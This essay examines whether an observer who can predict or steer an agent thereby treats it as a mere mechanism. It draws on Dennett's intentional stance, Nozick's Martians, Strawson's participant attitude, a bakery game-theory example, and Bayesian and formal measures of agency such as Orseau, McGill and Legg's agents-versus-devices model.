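# Whether strong predictive power over an agent reduces it to a mere mechanism

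## What it means to predict an agent and to treat it as a mechanism

A shopkeeper has served the same customer for ten years. He comes in at eight each morning and buys a rye loaf. If the rye has sold out, he takes the seeded loaf, and if she puts a tray of cinnamon buns beside the till, he buys a bun as well. She is almost never wrong about what he will buy. Cases like this raise two questions, which philosophers and game theorists have studied with much stronger predictors. The first is whether a person is still an agent to an observer who can foresee the person's every act, or only a device with known outputs. The second is whether the shopkeeper is mildly dominating the customer or mildly cooperating with him when she uses his own tastes to get him to buy a bun.

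For both questions, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can explain by its goals and beliefs. This includes people, many animals and some machines, and an agent may or may not be conscious. A predictor is an observer that forecasts an agent's choices, whether or not it then acts on the forecast. Steering means choosing what to show or offer an agent so that it does what the steerer wants. The shopkeeper makes predictions every day, and on the days she bakes buns she is also steering.

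### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting how the same system will behave. His example was a chess-playing computer whose human opponent is trying to predict its moves. Suppose the opponent has left a knight where the computer could capture it, but the computer would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. The opponent wants to predict whether the computer will take the knight.

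From the physical stance, the opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of physics to trace the energy of the typed-in move through every component until a reply is printed. Dennett thought this would succeed in principle but called it "a pointless and herculean labor". From the design stance, the opponent ignores the machine's physical makeup and follows its program by hand, finds that the program scores some quiet move above the capture, and predicts the quiet move. From the intentional stance, the opponent needs neither the wiring nor the program. The opponent treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and has information about the board, then works out its best move. Taking the knight would lose a rook, which is worth more, so the opponent predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) explains such a move in the same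 way, by saying that the computer knows this line of play loses the rook and does not want to lose it.

A prediction from the intentional stance fails if the chess program plays badly, because it relies on the program being well designed. A prediction from the design stance fails if a component burns out, and such a breakdown can be predicted only from the physical stance. But the intentional stance may be the only one people can manage. In 1971, Dennett judged that the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

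The choice of stance is practical, and one person can take all three towards a chess computer: the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it. But the observer doesn't decide whether a stance works. One could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but as Dennett pointed out, everybody already knew it would, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. In chess they add a great deal, because they narrow the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

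The shopkeeper could be using either of two methods. She may be extending a pattern she has noticed in what her customer does each morning, which is closer to the design stance. Or she may know that he likes rye and has a train to catch, and work out what it would make sense for him to do. Dennett (1973) says in *Mechanism and Responsibility* that intentional predictions rest on what would be reasonable in the circumstances, not on long experience with the particular system. The two methods give the same forecast on an ordinary morning but different ones when something new happens, such as a rival bakery opening next to the station.

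### What "mere mechanism" can mean

To call an agent a mere mechanism is to treat it as having no goals or reasons worth taking into account. This can mean that they don't matter for explaining what the agent does, for choosing a strategy toward it, or for deciding how to treat it morally, and an argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

In the explanatory sense, a system is a mere mechanism if an account of its behaviour loses nothing by leaving out beliefs and goals. An alarm clock is a mere mechanism in this sense, and a person can be one in some respects. Dennett imagines a man who cannot say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred and a layman suspects a bet, but both explanations fail when a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain. It is harder to say whether a complete physical account of ordinary action would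 also rule out explanations based on beliefs and goals.

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Norman Malcolm (1968) imagined a small boy running after a ball, and a neurological technician who could predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the state of his nervous system, without regard to where the ball was. Malcolm thought that if such demonstrations became common, people would come to regard one another as mechanisms and stop thinking of behaviour as the product of desires and intentions. In a postscript, he admitted that he had not really proved that neurological explanations are incompatible with explanations by desires and intentions. Dennett held that they are compatible, and that examples like the lesion mislead because they are so simple. If a physiologist presented twenty volumes of fine print as the design of a man's behavioural control system, Dennett argued, it would be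 much less clear what the word "merely" added to calling the man a mechanism.

In the strategic sense, an agent is a mere mechanism to a predictor who has the power to fix its behaviour by choosing its inputs. A common example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the threshold and inspects again. In the usual version of the story, she does this forty times. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879, and found that Fabre's results were mixed. Wasps in some colonies repeated the inspection for as long as he had the patience to continue, but those in another colony of the same species began to drag the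 cricket straight in after two or three trials. Even for the wasps that kept repeating the inspection, the experiment shows control over only one routine.

An agent with good beliefs and goals can be in the wasp's position. Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* reprints a letter from Peter Ashley, whose dog wanted the chair he was sitting in. When whimpering didn't work, she went to the front door and scratched at it. Ashley got up to let her out, and she ran back and took the chair. The dog got him to move even though he acted for a reason. Dennett noted that she may simply have learned that scratching brings her master to the door, without planning to deceive him. If so, she controlled his behavior without treating him as an agent.

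The moral sense goes back to P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson began with how much people care about one another's intentions. If someone treads on another person's hand, the pain may be the same whether it was an accident or an act of contempt, but the resentment will differ. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings belong to what he called the participant attitude, the attitude of someone who is involved with another person and expects some goodwill from them. Some excuses, such as "He didn't mean to", remove the resentment but not the participant attitude. Others, such as "He's only a child", suggest that resentment was never an appropriate response to this person.

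Excuses of the latter kind invite the objective attitude, which means seeing a human being as a subject for treatment or social policy, as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". A person who takes this attitude can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that one can fight someone regarded in this way but not quarrel with him, and can negotiate with him but at most pretend to reason with him. In practice the two attitudes mix. Parents shift gradually from one to the other as a child grows up, and a psychoanalyst suspends ordinary reactions to a patient in the hope that this will become unnecessary.

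People can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults, to escape the strain of involvement, to help with policy or out of curiosity, though Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up for long. He denied that people ever take it because they have concluded that determinism is true of the behaviour in front of them. In the moral sense, then, an agent is a mere mechanism to anyone who manages it instead of addressing it. A shopkeeper who moves the buns to the till because she knows her customer will then buy one is managing him. If she tells him that they are fresh and asks whether he would like one, she is addressing him, even though she may sell the same number of buns either way.

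Dennett complained that Strawson had conflated adopting the intentional stance toward an agent with making a moral commitment to it. A hunter who stalks a tiger by asking what he would do in its place adopts the intentional stance without making any moral commitment to the tiger. Nor does anyone wrong a chess computer by taking it apart after the game. This seems right, so crediting an agent with goals does not settle how one ought to treat it. But Dennett also equated the objective attitude with his design and physical stances, which seems hasty. Strawson allowed for negotiating with a person one regards objectively, and it is hard to see how anyone could negotiate without some estimate of what the other side wants. A skilled manager of people may also study their goals closely.

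### From forecasting to steering

Predictive power over an agent comes in three grades. At the lowest, the predictor knows what the agent will do. Someone who has glimpsed the customer's shopping list knows that he will buy rye today, but may not know what he would do if there were none. At the next grade, the predictor knows what the agent would do under each possible input. If *x* is the input (what is on the shelf) and *f*(*x*) is the agent's response, a reader of the shopping list knows one value of *f*, while the shopkeeper, after ten years, knows something close to the whole function. At the highest grade, the predictor can also choose *x*. The shopkeeper can then bring about any response that some input would produce, but no others, so if no display would make the customer buy fish, she cannot get him to buy it by changing the display, even if she can predict him perfectly.

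Theologians call the purest form of the middle grade "middle knowledge." The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows, before deciding what to create, what every free creature would do in any circumstances. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge*, proponents see this as the key to reconciling divine providence with human freedom. A creator who also decides which circumstances come about has the highest grade as well, and for this reason critics have accused Molina's God of manipulation.

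A forecast alone gives the predictor no such hold over the agent, though the predictor may still act on the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor decides whether to put money in a box based on what it expects the agent to choose.

Steering also differs from tampering. In a darker version of Malcolm's story, the technician controls the boy's limbs by altering his nervous system at will, regardless of what the boy sees or wants. Dennett distinguished inputs that take effect as information from those that bypass the agent's reasoning. Threats, bribes and lies mostly take effect as information, because they exploit the victim's rationality. Steering an agent through its own goals therefore includes serious wrongs as well as harmless cases like the cinnamon buns. Philip Pettit's account of domination, as subjection to another's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices,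 is one attempt to explain what separates the wrongful cases from the harmless ones.

### Payoff and best response

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe such situations compactly. A payoff is a number that is higher the more a player values an outcome. Suppose the shopkeeper has oven space for only one kind of bread. Her regular customer dislikes white bread and could go to the supermarket instead, but rye costs more to make and few other people buy it. In each cell of the table, the first payoff is hers and the second is his.

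| | He comes in | He goes to the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| She bakes rye | 2, 3 | −1, 1 |
| She bakes white | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. His best response is to come in if she bakes rye, which gives him 3 rather than 1, and to go to the supermarket if she bakes white, which gives him 1 rather than 0. Her best response is to bake white in either case, because it gives her 3 rather than 2 if he comes in and 1 rather than −1 if he stays away. If neither can see or foresee what the other will do, she therefore does best to bake white. He can work that out and go to the supermarket, and each of them gets 1.

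Now suppose he can look through the window before he decides, and she knows in advance how he will respond. If she bakes white, he will go to the supermarket and she will get 1, but if she bakes rye, he will come in and she will get 2. So she bakes rye, and he gets 3. Rye is still not her best response to his coming in, but she bakes it because he will come in only if she does. A predictor at the highest grade can use this dependence.

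The outcome depends on the payoffs. Suppose the supermarket closes, so he goes without bread if he stays away, and his payoff for staying away drops from 1 to −1. He will now come in whatever she bakes, because even white bread, at 0, beats −1. Knowing this, she bakes white and gets 3, and he gets 0. She predicts him no better than before, and he still makes his best response to what he sees in the window, but he has lost the alternative that made baking rye worthwhile for her.

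## Martian physicists who can predict people without mentioning beliefs

An observer who could trace every circuit of a chess computer could predict its moves without the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett reports a similar objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that Martians far more intelligent than humans come to Earth, and that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians see Wall Street's brokers and bids as clouds of subatomic particles. They are such good physicists that they can predict, days in advance, which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without supposing that anyone on Wall Street wants or believes anything.

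The objection is awkward for Dennett, who held that a believer is simply a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. He denied that a lectern is a believer because attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power, but attributing beliefs to a stockbroker adds none for the Martians either. By the same test, the broker seems to be a believer for his colleagues but, like the lectern, not for the Martians. Belief would then be in the eye of the beholder, "provided the beholder shares our intellectual limitations".

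### The stockbroker and the dinner guest

Dennett grants that the Martians can predict everything, but argues that they could still miss a real pattern in the world. Suppose they watch a broker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. The effect on the market would have been the same if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements and sounds, or if someone else had placed it. Dennett thinks that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed the pattern. He compares them to someone who doesn't realise that many different devices can serve as an engine's spark plug, and so hasn't understood engines.

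Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets someone as "dear", repeats that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid hitting another vehicle. As far as the Martian can tell, the Earthling knows nothing about the intersection. It is also unclear to the Martian how the Earthling knew that the man who got out to buy the wine would get back in. He says the Earthling's prediction would look like magic to anyone without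 the notions of belief and desire.

The Earthling needs so little information because the husband will correct for most of what goes wrong on the way. If a road is closed, he will take another, and if one shop has no wine, he will try the next. Dennett opens his essay with Somerset Maugham's story of a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night. Fatalists think some events will happen whatever people do. Dennett calls them wrong but "almost right", because people with a purpose will get around many accidents.

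When Dennett presented the argument in Oxford, an audience member pointed out that the Earthling is made of particles too, so the Martian could have used physics to predict the Earthling's announcement and would not have been surprised by it. Dennett agreed that the Martian would foresee the words, but replied that it would still be baffled by how a piece of machinery so cut off from the car and the shop could produce a true sentence about them.

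Dennett admits that the story also has a flaw. A Martian who competes against an Earthling already regards the Earthling as having beliefs and wanting to win. He suggests avoiding this by having the Earthling learn Martian and come in disguise, but he also uses the flaw to make a further argument. The Martians observe, theorise, predict and communicate, and beings who do these things must see themselves as having beliefs and aims. To learn what others know, they must see them the same way. A Martian can take the physical stance towards itself for some purposes, but it can't take only that stance. The Martians therefore have the concepts of belief and desire, and at worst they fail to apply them to people.

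This second argument proves less than the first was meant to, because it shows only that the Martians could recognise human beliefs, not that they would have any reason to look for them. People usually need to know what others believe in order to learn from them or work with them, and Martians who can calculate everything would have little to learn from humans.

### Patterns and compression

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more exact account of what the Martians would miss. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each, using a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. The program then added a different amount of random noise to each frame, so the bars are almost perfect in one frame and invisible in another.

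Sending one of these frames to a friend dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. If the bars are visible, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett borrowed the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

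The pattern can survive quite heavy noise. If a fraction *p* of the dots depart from the bars at random, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The list takes about 73 bits with 1% of the dots wrong and about 730 with 25% wrong, which is still fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot separately. With half of them wrong, it takes the full 900, and the few extra bits that describe the bars are wasted.

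This test does not depend on the observer. Someone given the same data as a string of letters and digits would probably never notice the bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

Dennett's next example is a world in which ordinary people can predict as well as Nozick's Martians. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and its state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who knows the present state of the grid can use this rule to compute every later state without error.

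People who play with Life soon stop thinking about single cells and talk instead about "gliders", groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid, and "eaters", which can destroy a glider in four ticks. In principle, one could build a computer from such parts and have it play chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across and the machine would look like a hazy galaxy.

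An observer could predict what the galaxy will do next by computing trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could instead work out White's best move. The second method is riskier, since stray debris might break the machine. The galaxy is playing chess even though one simple rule determines the state of every cell.

### What a perfect predictor would miss

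The test of compression helps less against the Martians than it first seems to. The shortest complete record of the galaxy's history is probably its starting state plus the rule, and adding statements about chess would do little to shorten it. The Martians have a record like this for the Earth. Beliefs and desires offer a partial description, which lets someone predict a few important facts about the future from a few facts about the present, as in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. This is valuable to anyone short of information or computing time. Dennett says in a footnote that physical predictions trump intentional ones but require an amount of computation that is "usually unbearable". The Martians, however, have all the information and computing time they need.

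So the Martians can predict everything that happens, and they could also work out what would have happened in other circumstances. They could calculate what the market would have done if the broker had had a cold, or if a colleague had made the call, and they would get the same answer each time. But they would have no account of what these cases have in common, which is that in each one someone orders 500 shares of General Motors.

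Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought that this sort of unity was what justified talk of beliefs. If an aquatic animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a trace of a certain chemical, a simple link between stimulus and response covers all the facts, and saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal may get food in many different ways, after many different sights and smells. Each episode may have a chemical explanation, which Bennett allows would be deeper, but the chemistry would not show that in every episode the animal does something likely to get it food. He called this the unity condition. It rules out thermostats, which Dennett was willing to credit with a few beliefs, but a stockbroker meets it no matter how much physics the Martians know.

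The missing unity also matters for explaining why things happen. Dennett gives the example of a New York restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The same sign would draw a smaller crowd in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by would understand it, and changing the colour of the letters would affect the crowd less than changing what they mean. The Martians could predict the size of each crowd, but to explain why one sign works better than another, they would do best to ask what people come to believe when they read it.

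McGregor and Chrisley (2020) are more sceptical. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, they point out that a rolling rock would puzzle Dennett's Martian just as much as the dinner guest does. An Earthling looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing for the rock to get stuck on, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian calculates every bounce, notices that the Earthling knows nothing about them, and finds the correct prediction miraculous. Since the rock has no beliefs, the Martian's puzzlement can't show that the Martian has overlooked any. The Martian is puzzled because Dennett lets it reason only forwards from causes, never backwards from likely outcomes.

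This seems to me a good objection to the contest but not to the example of the stockbroker, which doesn't depend on anyone's surprise.

 

McGregor and Chrisley offer their own thought experiment, about a scientist who has no concept of a mind. A ball rolls down a surface and drops from one of two chutes, 10 centimetres apart. A small blob starts from a fixed place on the floor, and in over 90% of trials it is under the correct chute within five seconds. The scientist doesn't know how the blob works, but from where it usually ends up and how fast it can move, she can work out that it must already be on the correct side of the floor after three seconds. In effect, she is treating the end point as a goal. If she then learns which parts of its surroundings can affect the blob, she can improve her predictions by imagining a world that may differ from the real one and asking what movement would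 bring the blob to the ball there. The imagined world plays the part of a belief.

The experiment suggests that even a strict physicist who didn't know the blob's inner workings would end up attributing something like beliefs and goals to it. The Martians know people's inner workings, so they wouldn't have to do the same with them.

Missing this pattern would hardly limit a Martian's ability to control people. To get the broker to buy General Motors, the Martian could check possible headlines and telephone calls until it found one that would produce the purchase. The broker would be a mere mechanism to the Martian in the strategic sense, even though the Martian could not explain what the successful headlines had in common.

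### Mild realism and its critics

Several critics have complained that Dennett wants beliefs to be both objective and dependent on the observer's stance. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of a consensus he saw emerging among philosophers that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, found that some passages treat beliefs as "idealized fictions" and others as something more solid, and accused Dennett of making bold claims and then retracting them.

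Dennett answered by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but scientists use it because it helps to represent real forces. Peter Smith had objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and Fred Dretske that they are perfectly real. Dennett called his own position "mild realism" and placed it between those of Jerry Fodor and Richard Rorty. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, rather like written sentences. According to Rorty, the pattern we describe in terms of beliefs exists only for the people who see it. Dennett argued against Rorty that people who predict others by their beliefs do much better than chance, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on astrology.

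Mild realism does leave the observer some choice about which pattern to use. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who credit a woman called Ella with somewhat different beliefs and desires. Their predictions do about equally well over the years, but they disagree about some cases. In one, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Both patterns exist, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which man had described her real beliefs.

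This partly answers the charge of inconsistency. How well each description predicts Ella is objective, and the observer chooses only between equally good descriptions. Both patterns would still exist if the Martians used neither description.

Stich raises a harder problem. Dennett had conceded that a startling discovery could show that some people aren't believers, for example that they were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Yet the intentional stance would predict the puppets' behaviour as well as ever, so Stich concludes that the kind of belief that matters morally can't just be a convenient way of predicting behaviour. A defender of Dennett could reply that the pattern in the puppets' behaviour is real, but that the beliefs and desires behind it belong to the Martians. This is plausible, but it means that one has to know what produces a puppet's movements, as well as the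 movements themselves, to tell whose beliefs they are. Nozick's Martians only watch the broker, whose own brain still produces his behaviour, so their predictions give no similar reason to think that his beliefs belong to someone else.

### Agency as the observer's ignorance

Some people accept the conclusion that Dennett resisted. On their view, to call something an agent is to admit that one can't explain or predict it, so people would be automata to a perfect predictor. In a 1948 report quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training", and that if we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent. But Turing was describing when people are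 inclined to see intelligence, and the claim that agency consists only in that inclination goes further.

Everyday experience gives the view some support. When a program keeps crashing, a user may feel that it is being spiteful, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. A skilled fighting-game player who knows exactly how a friend will react when cornered may start to feel that the friend is one of the computer's characters. A champion may then beat the skilled player just as easily by predicting that player's reactions.

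But many things are unpredictable without seeming like agents. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, yet few people think the coin has goals. A defender of the view could reply that people do know the odds of a coin toss, and that agency appears only where they can't even give odds. A tornado that turned towards someone whichever way they ran might well seem to be hunting them, but that would be because it kept heading for the same target. One that wandered just as unpredictably without following anyone would not give that impression.

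Things can also be predictable and still be agents. Suppose a programmer writes a simulated robot that searches the screen for particles of food and eats them. She knows every line of its code, but she can still sensibly call it a very limited kind of agent, because it finds the food from any starting point. The robot may be too simple to count as an agent by Bennett's standard, but if so, that is because of how it behaves, and it would be equally true for someone who had never seen the code. The friend in the fighting game seems robotic mainly because he keeps making the same mistake. A chess player who reliably found the best move would be predictable to other strong players, but they would hardly think him less of an agent for it.

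A more careful version of the view makes agency relative to an observer without equating it with ignorance. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post for AI alignment researchers, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer. The second claim is hard to dispute, since what an observer already knows affects how much the stance can add. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), noting that what people know about a thermostat is often easiest to express in terms of beliefs and goals, even though repairmen use the design and physical stances. But the first claim doesn't follow from the second. A stance can be useless to the Martians because they already have a better method,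 or useless to everyone because there is no pattern to find, and only the second would show that the stockbroker has no beliefs.

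## A computer that estimates whether a system is an agent

If the value of the intentional stance depends on what an observer already knows, one can specify exactly what an observer knows and calculate from that. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this with a computer program as the observer. The program tracks a triangle as it moves one cell at a time around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and calculates the probability that the triangle is an agent.

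It compares two families of hypotheses. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it and which way it last moved. One such device follows walls by turning whenever it meets one. If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a shortest route there, apart from occasional mistakes. For each family, the program calculates how probable the observed moves would be, averaged over all the members of the family. Call the average *D* for devices and *A* for agents. The program starts by giving the two families equal odds, so Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

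P(agent | moves) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

In an invented example, the triangle is in a corridor, facing right, with the red balloon ahead of it and the other three behind, and it moves right five times. If the triangle is a device, it has a fixed chance of moving in each of the four directions when the cell ahead is empty and its last move was to the right. These chances are unknown, so the program averages over all their possible values, which gives five moves to the right a probability of 3! × 5!/8! = 1/56, or about 0.018.

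An agent that wants the red balloon and makes mistakes at a rate ε will move right five times with probability (1 − ε)⁵. This averages 1/6 over all error rates from 0 to 1. An agent that wants one of the other balloons would have to make five mistakes in a row and pick the same one of three wrong directions each time. The average probability of this is (1/3)⁵ × 1/6, or about 0.0007. Averaged over the four goals, *A* is about 0.042. The probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.042/(0.042 + 0.018), or about 70%.

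If all four balloons are behind the triangle, the same five moves leave *D* at 0.018, but *A* drops to 0.0007 and the probability of an agent falls to about 4%.

For longer paths, *D* is a product with one factor for each situation the triangle has been in. Each factor is 3! × *n*₁! *n*₂! *n*₃! *n*₄!/(*n* + 3)!, where *n* is the number of times the situation arose and *n*₁ to *n*₄ count the moves made in each direction in that situation. For an agent with a given goal and only one best move at each step, a path of *T* moves that includes *k* best moves has probability *k*!(*T* − *k*)!/(*T* + 1)! × (1/3)^(*T* − *k*).

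Orseau and colleagues reported the negative natural logarithms of *D* and *A*. A lower score means a better fit, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
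| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The roundabout route to the blue balloon still favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach. The path towards two balloons favours an agent only if the program allows agents to switch goals. With fixed goals, the agent score is 92.14 and the path favours a device. The program rates the random path as 92% likely to come from a device, but only because it has no third option. A model that gave each direction a one-in-four chance at every step would have scored 138.6, better than both families. All the tests used small grids, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would do on an animal or a large program.

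### When the device model is perfect

Suppose the observer's device model improves until it predicts every move the triangle makes with probability 1, as Nozick's Martians could predict a stockbroker's. Orseau and colleagues don't discuss this case, but in their formula *D* would then be 1, and the probability that the triangle is an agent would be *A*/(1 + *A*), which can never exceed one half. In the corridor with the red balloon ahead, that probability falls from 70% to 4%. After a hundred moves towards the balloon, it would be about 0.25%.

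The probability falls so low because this observer knew the right device in advance but still had to infer the triangle's goal and error rate. If it had also known that the triangle wanted the red balloon and never made mistakes, *A* would be 1 too, and the probability would stay at the prior of exactly one half. Behaviour can't favour either description when both predict it perfectly, so an observer that started with a probability of 90% that the triangle was an agent would have ended with 90%.

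An observer that doesn't know the right device in advance has to search for it, so it matters how compactly each family describes the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a description of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so that each extra bit halves the weight. Their example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move without looking ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas describing it as an agent takes only the goal of winning at Go. A stone is easier to describe as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola.

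This advantage is limited if devices can be arbitrary computer programs. One such program is a general planner followed by a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner. If the planner takes 200 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can't rise much above 2²⁰⁰ to 1, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this limit. But since their agents' planning isn't penalised, almost everything might then look like an agent, so they propose penalising long goals more heavily. They mention a prior that reflects the observer's computing power and background knowledge, but they don't develop one. The Martians would need such a prior, and since they can easily do the physics calculations, it would presumably favour devices.

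So a perfect device model doesn't by itself reduce the probability of agency to zero. If an observer's probability does fall, this means only that the agent family has become less useful to that observer, just as beliefs and desires are less useful to the Martians.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how accurately one can predict it from a given goal, allowing for every level of competence. The score doesn't involve a comparison with a device model, so a Martian and a human who considered the same goal would calculate the same score for the system.

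### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer has to make first. The paper takes an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal, and it argues that each of these properties requires a choice.

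The boundary is the easiest case. When someone uses a stick, an observer can count it as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives another example, based on a thought experiment in physics. A demon guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they end up on the left, so an observer of the gas alone could describe it as having the goal of shrinking. If the observer includes the demon in the system, different starting points no longer lead to the same final state, because the demon's memory records where each molecule came from. Samengo concludes that goals disappear from a complete description of the universe and that agents are constructs of their observers. But moving the boundary only changes which system one is asking about.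 The gas gathers on the left whether or not anyone singles it out, and an observer who tracked every particle could confirm this.

According to Abel and colleagues, whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables are included in a causal model. They cite earlier work in which one choice of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. This second question looks more like a disagreement about a word, since people on either side can accept the same description of what the system does.

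The goal is the hardest case, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether attributing the goal is useful.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) accepts a similar conclusion, that measures of goal-directedness are not objective and show only how well a formal model fits a system. The example of velocity suggests that this inference is hasty. A passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the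 platform, but nobody infers that velocity is unreal or belongs to the people watching. Once someone has chosen a frame, the passenger's velocity is no longer up to them. Similarly, once the program has its two families and its prior, arithmetic determines the 70% figure.

But the comparison is imperfect. Physicists have exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues say that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. Physicists also treat all steadily moving frames as equally good, whereas some frames for agency are better than others. Assuming that a dog wants a chair helps to predict what it will do next, but assuming that a rock wants to seem like a rock does not. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power.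 If so, agency is relative to a frame but still real.

### A goal for every deterministic system

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a general result of the kind illustrated by the rock's goal. Simon McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*. The 2025 paper covers only when a system behaves as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether real agents need something more. It describes a system by what the system does next and what system it then becomes, given its input, without mentioning internal state. Mathematicians call this kind of definition coinductive.

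An observer credits the system with a goal and beliefs by imagining an environment in which a success may occur at each step. The observer may do this if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system's behaviour is the single best behaviour for some imagined environment if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that its history fully determines what it does.

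Half of the proof constructs an environment to fit the system. The system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it behaves exactly as it actually does, but if it ever does anything else, it can no longer succeed. The real system is therefore certain to succeed eventually. A system that did something different at the first step would have only one chance, so it would fail with probability 1/4, and any other departure also carries some risk of failure. By this method, Dennett's lectern counts as a perfectly rational agent that believes it will be doomed if it moves. The other half concerns random behaviour, which is a mixture of other behaviours. Its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well, and the random behaviour can't be the single best.

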